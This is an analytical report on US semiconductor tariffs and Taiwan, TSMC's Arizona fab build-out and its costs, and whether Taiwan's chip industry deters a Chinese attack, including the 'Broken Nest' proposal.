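In the fall of 2025, before either deal, Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips. Cheng said the two sides had not discussed such a split, and Taiwan did not accept it. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, said serious talks were impossible without a definition of the split. In 3DTested's *Washingtons ambition for a 50 50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan*, he asks whether it would include older chips and advanced packaging, and whether it would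 apply to chips used in the United States or to all the chips US companies buy.

While the Section 232 investigation was under way, the administration was reportedly considering a goal of making half of the chips the United States needs. Since the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips, this would be about an eighth of world production. According to CreditSights' *US Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency Strategy*, this was feasible in about five years, mostly because of TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Trump has since said he wants half of the entire chip market by the end of his term, which would be four times as much.

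In January 2026 Lutnick set a different goal, to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. This political target has no evident connection with Bernstein's 40 percent. Finviz's *'Impossible!': Taiwan Slams The Brakes On US Demands For 40% Chip Shift* reports that Cheng said she had told Washington the move was "impossible", because Taiwan had built its network of chip companies over decades and could not move it. She expects capacity in Taiwan to keep growing while companies expand abroad. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* reports that Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, predicted that the United States would have less than 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production by 2029.

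### Did the threat bring investment?

The timing of TSMC's announcements suggests that tariff pressure led it to commit more money to the United States. TSMC raised its planned U.S. investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, and the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the increase largely to the threat of tariffs. TSMC raised the figure to $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January trade agreement with that increase.

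The quotas also give a foundry a strong reason to build in the United States. A company that ships 250,000 wafers a month there at $20,000 each would owe $9 billion a year under a 15 percent tariff, and a US fab for 100,000 wafers a month would remove all of it. At the costs used earlier ($35 billion over ten years for 30,000 wafers a month, and 28 percent more in the United States), making 100,000 wafers a month there would add about $3.3 billion a year. On these rough and somewhat dated numbers, building would cost less than paying any tariff above about 5.5 percent. But if only 50,000 of the 250,000 wafers went directly to the United States, the tariff would cost $1.8 billion a year, and the company would do better to pay it.

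Much of the $250 billion was not new. The $165 billion that TSMC had announced ten months before the memorandum equals two-thirds of it, and Cheng said the total was based on companies' existing plans. TSMC says it invests according to market conditions and its customers' needs. Demand for AI chips was rising quickly throughout this period, and TSMC was also building more fabs in Taiwan, where US tariffs gave it no incentive to build. It would probably have expanded in Arizona without the tariff threat, though perhaps more slowly. The threat accounts for at most the $200 billion added since Trump returned to office, and nobody has shown how much of that was due to demand.

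Tariffs also do not train engineers. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, told Taiwan News that the deal did too little to address the shortage of skilled workers and the high production costs that have delayed TSMC's Arizona fabs.

### The cost to US data centers

US fabs and packaging plants cannot yet replace Taiwan's AI processors, so in the short run a tariff on those processors would mostly raise prices. A 25 percent tariff would add $750 million to the cost of a data center with 100,000 processors at $30,000 each. The January tariff avoids this by exempting chips for US data centers. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the Commerce Department owed Trump an update on that market by July 1 but had not published one by late August. The update could lead him to change the exemption.

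Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents large technology companies, which would pay much of the tariff, so its figures may be high. But the administration does face a conflict, because it wants AI data centers as well as fabs on US soil. If cloud companies can use TSMC's exemptions, the cost would fall mainly on smaller buyers.

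Culpium's *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US* argues that extending a tariff from chips to processor modules and other equipment would add little pressure on TSMC, because other companies add the extra value in those products. They do, but a tariff on chips alone would miss most of TSMC's products, which enter the country inside other goods. A broad tariff would put more pressure on TSMC than a narrow one, but it would also do more harm to US buyers, and the administration will struggle to avoid that trade-off.

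### What Taiwan got in return

Taiwan's commitments are harder to reverse than the US ones. A fab in Arizona will stay there even if tariffs change. The general tariff rate Taiwan negotiated lost its legal basis within weeks, and it could rise to 25 percent if US officials are dissatisfied. The quotas give relief from a tariff that is not yet in place, and their value depends on a list that the two governments have not finished.

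Taiwan's government replies that it secured its terms before the tariff arrived and did not have to order companies to do anything they had not already planned. It also says that if another country negotiates a chip tariff below 15 percent, Taiwan will get the same rate. Cheng called the investments an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry rather than a relocation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026).

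The trade imbalance gives Washington a reason to ask for more. Taiwan's surplus with the United States more than doubled in 2025, from $64.7 billion to $150.1 billion, mostly because US companies were buying chips and servers for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the agreement will reduce it much. Taiwan's planned purchases of US goods average about $17 billion a year, including what it would have bought anyway.

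## TSMC's factories in the United States

US pressure on TSMC has so far produced one working advanced fab, which makes 4-nanometer chips on a campus in north Phoenix, Arizona. A second fab there should start making 3-nanometer chips in 2027, and TSMC is unlikely to make 2-nanometer chips in the United States before 2028. The company has pledged $265 billion for the campus but has not said when it will spend the money. TSMC also owns a fab in Washington State that uses older 8-inch wafers.

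### What is running, being built and planned

The first Phoenix fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024 with N4, a 4-nanometer process. Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase* cites an estimate that the fab produces 24,000 wafers a month, at or near its full capacity. That is less than 2 percent of TSMC's total.

TSMC's customers in Arizona include Apple, AMD and Nvidia. At a ceremony in Phoenix on December 4, 2026, Apple's Tim Cook said he expected Arizona to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said her company had shipped millions of server processors made there, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. Cook's figure is consistent with the fab's estimated capacity of 288,000 wafers a year. About 640 dies the size of a phone processor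 fit on a wafer, and at a 90 percent yield roughly 575 would work. Apple's order would then take about 175,000 wafers, or 60 percent of annual capacity. The true share is probably lower, because some Apple chips are smaller.

TSMC has finished building the second fab and is installing the machines. It originally planned to start production in 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date to the second half of 2027 because US customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. In October it narrowed that to the third quarter.

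The third fab will use N2 and A16. TSMC says it aims to reach volume production there by the end of the decade, but 聯合新聞網 reported after the October earnings call that the fab could start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. Taiwan's limits on moving new processes abroad could delay the fab. TSMC began early construction of the fourth fab and the first packaging plant in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The December ceremony marked the start of the fifth fab.

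The table's target dates for the later fabs and the packaging plants come from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Running | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
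| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early construction | Target of 2030 |
| Fifth fab | Newer than A16 | Ground broken | Target of 2030 |
| Sixth fab | Newer than A16 | Planned | Target of 2030 |
| Two packaging plants | Advanced packaging | First in early construction | Target of 2028 |
| Four or more further plants | 2-nanometer or newer, and packaging | Announced | No date |

The 2030 target leaves little room for delay. The first fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production in the first half of 2030. Phoenix Business Journal reports that construction of the first six fabs will continue beyond 2030.

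Officials also count the announced plants differently from TSMC. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. On the July earnings call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the newest money would pay for "probably" four or more plants, and confirmed that this included packaging, so the campus could end up with fewer than ten wafer fabs.

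### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its commitment several times since announcing the project. AZ Big Media's *TSMC will invest an additional $100 billion, add 3 Arizona facilities* describes the largest change to the plan, made in March 2025.

| Date | Total commitment | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | The first fab |
| By the end of 2024 | $65 billion | The second and third fabs |
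| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, advanced packaging and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four or more further plants |

The total stayed at $265 billion in December, although many people at the ceremony may have thought it had risen. Wei told the audience he was there "to announce another $100 billion", and President Trump then put the total at $365 billion. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC later confirmed the total had not changed. *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* (Stein, 2026) reports the company's explanation that Wei's $100 billion was the July increase.

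Even the $265 billion is more a goal than a budget. It equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the rate the company expects for 2026, $60 billion to $64 billion. Asked in July for a timeline, Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

Federal subsidies helped pay for the early fabs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded chip factories in the United States, and the Biden administration completed TSMC's award under it in November 2024. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that the award was for up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for the three-fab plan. The grant equals about 10 percent of that plan's $65 billion cost but 2.5 percent of the current total. These figures exclude a federal tax credit that chip factories can also claim.

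### Texas and Terafab

Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had sent teams to Texas to look at sites because large US customers wanted more capacity in the country. TSMC has since told Texas officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC has not committed to the project.

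TSMC is also discussing Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in neighboring Grimes County. Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* reports that the first phase would cost $16.8 billion and the whole project up to $119 billion. The chips would go into Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and SpaceX's planned orbital data centers.

Musk and Wei have described TSMC's possible role differently. On October 7, Musk said that his companies would build and run Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Eight days later, Wei said that "the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). Both could get what they want if TSMC leased a separate building and ran only that one. The two sides had announced no agreement by early December.

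Intel joined Terafab in April 2026 and was to supply its next process, 14A. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* points out that TSMC would bring its own process, which could replace 14A. If so, Terafab would add US production but leave the country more dependent on TSMC's technology.

### Why US fabs take longer and cost more

TSMC's first Arizona fab took up to three years to build, but the company can now build an overseas fab in four or five quarters, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper. Hartware attributes the faster construction to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management.

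TSMC's annual report for 2024 described construction of the second fab as complete, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027. Before then, workers have to install power, gas and water systems, move in the machines and get the process working.

Permits can delay a project before any of this begins. TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth fab and the first packaging plant in January 2026. On December 3 Trump signed a law intended to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects, but it is too early to tell how much it will help chip factories.

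Skilled workers are also scarce. TSMC needs specialists who can install electrical and mechanical systems in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where fabs process wafers. It employs about 3,500 people in Arizona, and Stein puts the planned on-site workforce at 18,000. The company offers free training for technicians, who do not need a college degree, but experienced process engineers take much longer to train. Some suppliers have followed TSMC to Phoenix, though the network there is still much smaller than Taiwan's.

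A small site also spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers. Suppose a site's water plants, gas supply, laboratories and support staff cost $1 billion a year to run, whatever its output. That adds about $3,500 to the cost of each wafer at 24,000 wafers a month, but about $830 at 100,000. Depreciation, the yearly loss in the machines' value, adds more per wafer while a new fab is partly empty. These are good reasons to build many fabs on one campus instead of scattering them, and they count against a single fab in Texas.

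TSMC reports the extra cost as a reduction in its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. According to 张, TSMC expected in October that new overseas fabs, including those in Japan and Germany, would lower the margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points is $3.5 billion, and 3 to 4 points would be $5.3 billion to $7 billion. TSMC's gross margin is about 66 percent, so it can easily afford this.

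BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated a 28 percent gap between US and Taiwanese costs before TSMC had built anything in Phoenix. The association represents US chip companies that wanted subsidies.

TSMC's forecast suggests a larger gap, at least in the early years. Hartware reports that fabs outside Taiwan could have about 20 percent of the company's capacity by 2028. If they brought in 20 percent of its revenue, their margins would have to be 15 to 20 points below Taiwan's to lower the company's margin by 3 to 4 points. Production in Taiwan costs about a third of revenue, so production abroad would cost roughly 45 to 60 percent more at the same prices. The true gap depends on how much revenue the overseas fabs earn, and it should narrow as they fill up and their annual depreciation falls.

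TSMC's Arizona subsidiary earned NT$4.2 billion (about $130 million) in the second quarter of 2025 but only NT$41 million in the third, according to Taiwan News. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) cites investors who expected depreciation and construction costs from the second fab to keep reducing profits.

TrendForce reports that the first fab's yields are comparable to those of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so poor yields do not seem to be part of the problem. But TSMC has not published the percentages, and the fab started with a process that engineers in Taiwan had already refined for years. TSMC has yet to show that it can match Taiwan's yields in Arizona with 3-nanometer chips or with N2's new transistors.

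### How much Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan

On April 17, 2025, Wei told investors that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once all six planned fabs were complete. *TSMC says it will manufacture 30% of most advanced chips in Arizona* (2025) gives the date, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* quotes his prediction that the site would become an "independent" manufacturing cluster. Arizona still had none of this capacity in December 2026. Hartware reports that TSMC expects to reach 30 percent by 2030, but that depends on finishing the fifth and sixth fabs on time.

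Wei's 30 percent figure predates the July 2026 expansion. The six-fab plan for Arizona includes four fabs for 2-nanometer or newer processes. If all fabs were the same size, the other 70 percent of capacity would equal about nine fabs. Four more fabs in Arizona would then raise its share to about 46 percent if Taiwan's capacity did not change. But TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. If these also doubled the planned capacity there, Arizona's share would stay at 30 percent.

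A cutoff today would stop all of TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer production. The Phoenix fab could keep making 4-nanometer chips for as long as it had materials and spare parts. About 60 of the largest AI dies fit on a wafer, so if half were usable, each wafer would supply 15 two-die processors like Nvidia's B300. In principle, using all 24,000 of the fab's monthly wafers for these dies would supply about 4.3 million processors a year, compared with the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Apple and AMD would have to give up all their capacity there, and Nvidia could not use the fab for its newer, 3-nanometer Rubin processors.

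But few of those dies would become finished processors, because TSMC's advanced packaging plants in Arizona are not ready. Packaging is scarce even in normal times, and Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth. Amkor, a US packaging company, also plans a plant near Phoenix.

If TSMC keeps to its plan, by 2030 losing Taiwan would remove about 70 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips instead of all of it. Output of AI processors could fall by more than 70 percent, because packaging may be scarcer than dies. If Arizona could make 30 percent of the dies TSMC needed for AI processors but package only 10 percent, output would fall by 90 percent. TSMC has not announced how much capacity its Arizona packaging plants will have.

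Losing the research engineers in Taiwan would take longer to affect production. TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because the fabs have to work closely with its researchers, Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Arizona could keep using processes it had already mastered, but its engineers would have less help when yields fell and might never receive the next process. Wei says developing a process such as A14 and bringing it to high volume takes five to seven years. The planned research center in Phoenix could preserve some of this expertise if TSMC staffs it with people who can develop new processes, not only improve existing ones.

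### Intel and Samsung

Intel depends on Taiwan much less than TSMC's Arizona fabs do. It develops its manufacturing processes in Oregon and makes its most advanced chips in Arizona. Its main 18A fab there will have more capacity than TSMC's first Phoenix fab when fully equipped, and 18A is a newer class of process than TSMC's N4. Intel also has its own advanced packaging, including EMIB-T, which competes with TSMC's packaging. When asked about EMIB-T in July, Wei said he welcomed the extra capacity and hoped it would succeed.

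In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using CHIPS Act grants that Intel had been awarded but had not received. The deal did not bring Intel the outside customers it needs, and they still provide only a small part of its foundry revenue. Much of Intel's capacity therefore protects the supply of its own processors rather than Nvidia's or Apple's.

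Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, has a large outside customer, Tesla, which signed a contract in 2025 to have its next-generation AI6 chip made there. Samsung develops its manufacturing processes in South Korea. If Taiwan were cut off, the Texas fab would keep its machines and local staff, but a war that spread to South Korea could separate it from Samsung's researchers.

Neither company could quickly take over a chip designed for TSMC. A customer that wants protection has to pay for a second design years before a crisis and buy enough chips from the second foundry to keep that foundry's production lines running. Tesla comes closest. It buys chips from TSMC, has ordered others from Samsung and is planning Terafab with Intel. Most chip designers sell into a more competitive market, and a second design would raise their costs without making their products better.

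## Whether Taiwan's chips make war less likely

Many people in Taiwan believe that US dependence on Taiwan's chips helps protect them from China. This belief is part of the "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too. The claim about China has grown weaker as US export controls have cut off China's access to the best chips. The claim about the United States has some support in official strategy, but President Trump talks more about ending US dependence on Taiwan's chips than about defending Taiwan, and each fab that TSMC opens in Arizona slightly reduces that dependence.

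### Where the idea comes from

In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, the journalist Craig Addison (2000) argued that an attack on Taiwan would cut off much of the world's computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. The United States had never promised to fight for Taiwan, but he thought its dependence on Taiwanese hardware made it "highly probable" that it would. He compared the situation to the Gulf War, in which he believed the United States had defended Kuwait mainly for its oil. Addison (2001) repeated the argument when he published his book *Silicon Shield*.

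Later versions of the argument relied more on China's own interests. Addison, who made a documentary on the subject in 2009, recalls on SemiWiki that Taiwanese companies had by then moved much of their electronics production to China. An attack would therefore have hurt factories there too. Andy Grove of Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times (2009). In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would make the company's fabs "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

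### Does China need the chips too much to attack?

A simple comparison shows how chips could affect China's decision. If its leaders weigh costs and benefits, they will attack only if

p × (U + F) > W + S + L

where p is the chance of success, U is the political value of controlling Taiwan, F is the value of any fabs that China could run afterward, W is the cost of the fighting, S is the cost of sanctions and lost trade, and L is the cost of losing Taiwan's chips. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, but they make it easier to see where the rival views differ.

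The claim that Taiwan's chips restrain China assumes that China would lose a lot if a war cut off the supply. China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, according to Asia Times. Many go into phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble for foreign brands, and US export controls do not stop most of that trade.

China's technology companies now have less to lose if a war cuts off Taiwan's chips. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* explains that the argument for chips as a deterrent was stronger in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build its technology sector. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, Jared McKinney (2024) points out that the more chips the United States denies China in peacetime, the less China has left to lose in a war. The November 2026 foundry rule went further by requiring licenses for many ordinary Chinese chips. Chinese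 regulators have also considered barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

That article argues that chips matter little to Beijing, because Xi has tied his legacy to unification and China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. A commentary in Taiwan News adds that sanctions would be an economic disaster for China whether or not Taiwan made chips. On this view, U and S are so large that L hardly matters. Defense Priorities, a US research group that favors military restraint, warns that Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing its chance of unification.

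McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because the costs have outweighed the benefits. He is right that costs still matter when a political aim is strong. But losing Taiwan's chips would change China's decision only if the costs and benefits of invading were already close.

### Could China run a captured fab?

Some Chinese writers see TSMC as a prize. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent economist and former government research official, called for seizing the company to secure China's industry. Trump told Bloomberg in 2024 that China would hesitate to bomb Taiwan because it did not want to lose the chip plants.

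If China seized Taiwan's fabs, they would probably be worth little to it in the short run. A leading-edge fab needs spare parts from the United States and Japan, specialized chemicals, and ASML's engineers to maintain its EUV machines. It also needs TSMC's own staff, many of whom might flee or refuse to work. Even the older, simpler machines in Chinese fabs depend on ASML for maintenance. Defense Priorities considers it implausible that China could keep Taiwan's industry producing without US and allied suppliers.

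McKinney is less sure about the long run. Chinese engineers have already done more with older lithography machines than many experts expected, and he thinks they might eventually find a "good enough" way to operate TSMC's machines. Even if the machines never made another chip, engineers could take them apart to help China build its own EUV equipment.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely. McKinney says disabling them remotely would work better than explosives because it could shut down the machines almost simultaneously, with less risk of an accident. But China might first cut the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet, and the satellite service Taiwan was acquiring was fairly easy to jam. A machine that stopped unless it received regular authorization would avoid this problem, but a broken cable could then halt production in peacetime.

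### Would the United States fight for the chips?

US presidents took military action to protect Taiwan before it was vital to the chip supply. Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, after China fired missiles near the island. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth partly because Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945. The United States can therefore have reasons to intervene besides chips, though chips may have since added to those reasons.

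The Trump administration has made chips an official reason to care about Taiwan, though a secondary one. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) attributes the focus on Taiwan "partly" to its dominance of chip production but "mostly" to its location, which gives access to the western Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. The strategy makes deterring a conflict a priority and keeps the long-standing US position of not supporting any unilateral change to the status quo. RealClearWire's *The New National Security Strategy's Dangerous Language on Taiwan* (2026) argues that both reasons are new to US strategy documents and mistaken.

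Trump sounded much less committed in a May 2026 interview, whose transcript Senate Democrats published as *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). He said he would like all the companies making chips in Taiwan to move to America because of the "heated situation" there. He said he did not want Taiwan to declare independence and expect the United States to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". He also said that if China did something harsh, it "would be met harshly", but he did not say who would respond.

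Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said the aim of moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain is to make the United States "self-sufficient". If the administration succeeded, the United States would lose one reason to defend Taiwan, though the island's location would be just as important as before. Neither man has said that the United States would then stop defending it.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The reported exchanges about Taiwan concerned independence and arms sales rather than chips:

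- In Beijing in May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The US summary did not mention Taiwan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US policy was unchanged, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared during the 2026 Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).
- In Washington in September, Xi urged Trump to persist in "opposing" Taiwanese independence. Trump did not adopt that wording, which would have gone further than the usual US position of not supporting independence. Neither government's closing summary mentioned Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026).
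- In Shenzhen in November, Xi said the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", as ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports. China's state news agency said Trump had told Xi that the United States does not support independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

Arms sales changed more than the wording did. In 1982 Washington assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales, but before the May summit Trump said he would discuss them with Xi. The $14 billion arms package was still waiting for Trump's approval in November. By then TSMC had raised the amount it committed to investing in the US to $265 billion, which had not been enough to secure the weapons.

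Strategic ambiguity makes it hard to infer from any of these statements what the United States would do. The policy is meant to make Beijing consider that the United States might intervene, without promising Taipei that it will. US dependence on Taiwan's chips makes intervention more believable, but Trump's remarks about distance make it less so.

Addison's comparison with Kuwait is also flawed because Kuwait's oil was still in the ground when the Gulf War ended, while a war over Taiwan could ruin the fabs that US forces had come to protect. Chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but a weaker reason to join one that has already stopped production.

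### Do export controls and the AI race raise the risk?

Export controls could also give China more to gain from an attack. McKinney argues that if Chinese companies fail to develop substitutes for the chips they cannot buy, taking Taiwan's industry by force may look like the only way to catch up. In the comparison above, controls would then reduce L and raise F. China's efforts to do without Taiwanese foundries are evidence against this, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. But a government that expected a war might also reduce its dependence on them first.

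China could gain from stopping Taiwan's fabs even if it could never use them, because US companies need them more. By the estimates cited earlier, the rest of the world has about five times as much AI computing power as China. If the rest of the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while China added only what its own fabs could make, the ratio would rise to about 9.5 to 1. If Taiwan's fabs stopped for that year and the rest of the world added nothing, the ratio would fall to about 3.7 to 1. The last figure assumes that Chinese fabs kept running despite war, sanctions and a shortage of foreign memory, so it probably exaggerates China's gain.

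Leaders would have a stronger incentive to deny chips to others if they expected AI to decide the balance of power. The Council on Foreign Relations says the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, and doubts that new US fabs will make much difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage. *Trump advisers fear China may invade Taiwan in next 5 years*, in The Indian Express, cites an Axios report that some of the president's advisers fear an attack before the United States can reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chips.

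However, an attack on the fabs would not affect the processors already in US data centers. If those were enough to decide the race within a year or two, cutting off new ones would come too late. China would gain most if the race lasted long enough for lost production to matter, but by then it might also have better chips of its own. Even then, it would have to weigh that gain against the risk of war with a nuclear power and an economic loss that Bloomberg estimates at 11 percent of China's GDP in the first year.

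### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed making the threat to China's chip supply explicit. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest. They argued that the United States could no longer count on deterrence by denial, or convincing China that an invasion would fail. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours and expected US and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

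McKinney and Harris recommended deterrence by punishment, so that China would expect even a successful invasion to do it more harm than good. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC's chips would halt its high-tech industries in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris cited Sweden as a precedent because it threatened to destroy its own iron mines to deter Nazi Germany.

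Chinese leaders might not believe Taiwan would carry out the threat, because once an invasion has begun, deterrence has failed and destroying the fabs would mostly deepen Taiwan's losses. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would start the destruction once an invasion was confirmed. They also proposed sanctions, armed resistance on the island and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They wrote that no single punishment would be enough and that Washington should also reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state.

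Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC. The head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up the company, and the defense minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States do it. McKinney blames part of the hostility on a Chinese disinformation campaign that presented the proposal as an American plot and usually left out that it applied only after a Chinese invasion. But Taiwanese people had reason to dislike the plan even without disinformation, because it would destroy their most valuable industry and assumed that China could conquer them.

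US strategists objected too. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name), called the threat unnecessary and counterproductive. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan's armed forces would need chips for their missiles during a war, and that an embargo could deny China chips without destroying the fabs.

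McKinney replies to Flournoy that an invasion would devastate the economy anyway, and that preserving the fabs makes sense only if the United States plans to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan. Flournoy's objection is stronger than he allows, because the fabs might survive an invasion that failed. The case for his proposal has also weakened, because China now depends less on TSMC's best chips and US AI companies depend on them more. If Beijing's aim were to deny those chips to the United States, destroying the fabs would achieve it. A remote shutdown is more useful because it would keep China from using the machines, and they might be restarted if Taiwan held out.

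### Would moving fabs abroad leave Taiwan less safe?

Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will have less reason to defend them once it can make its own chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's science and technology council, has promised not to let the industry be "hollowed out". When Taiwan's government said in January 2025 that TSMC could make 2-nanometer chips abroad, the Tom's Hardware article *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad* described the decision as lowering the silicon shield.

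US officials want domestic fabs partly so that a shortage of chips for weapons cannot prevent the country from fighting over Taiwan. A president who could keep US industry supplied would also be harder to intimidate with a blockade. US fabs would therefore give the United States less reason to protect Taiwan's chips, but they would also reduce the harm it would suffer from standing up to China.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry to Taiwan's. He fears that TSMC's spending in Arizona will increase the US economic stake in Taiwan and help drag the United States into a war. He writes that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" and that protecting fabs in Taiwan is not a good enough reason to fight China. His argument is plausible while the Arizona fabs depend on Taiwan for research, packaging and new processes,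 but it weakens as those fabs become able to operate without the parent company.

None of these effects is likely to be large before 2030, because most of TSMC's newest capacity will still be in Taiwan even if the company meets its schedule. China has a reason to act soon, since stopping Taiwan's fabs would hurt the United States most while it still depends on them, but also a reason to wait, since US intervention may become less likely once that dependence ends.

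The Council on Foreign Relations gives no poll figures for the fear it describes. Kastner's interviews in *Taiwanese non-pundit people express mixed feelings about Trump-Xi meeting* are an informal sample from May 2026. A patent engineer in Taipei thought Washington would not trade away Taiwan because that would give China control over advanced chips. A retired translator worried more about Chinese influence on Taiwan's politicians and media. Their comments show how people reason about the shield, but not how many oppose TSMC's fabs abroad. A useful poll would include separate questions about older processes and the newest ones, since a person might welcome a 4-nanometer fab in Arizona but want 2-nanometer production to stay in Taiwan.

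### What evidence could decide between these views

The long peace in the Taiwan Strait does not prove that chips deter China. *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) says that peace was "overdetermined" for decades: China had several reasons not to invade, including its inability to win quickly. Any one of them could have kept the peace, so the absence of war does not show which ones mattered.

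The rival views do make different predictions about what should happen as controls tighten and US production grows.

| View | What it predicts | What else could explain the same result |
|---|---|---|
| China's need for chips restrains it | China becomes more willing to risk war as it buys fewer Taiwanese chips | A stronger Chinese military |
| Political aims dominate | Chinese pressure follows Taiwanese elections and US statements | Beijing using political events as a pretext |
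| Controls give China a reason to act | Pressure rises after each new US restriction | Worse US-China relations in general |
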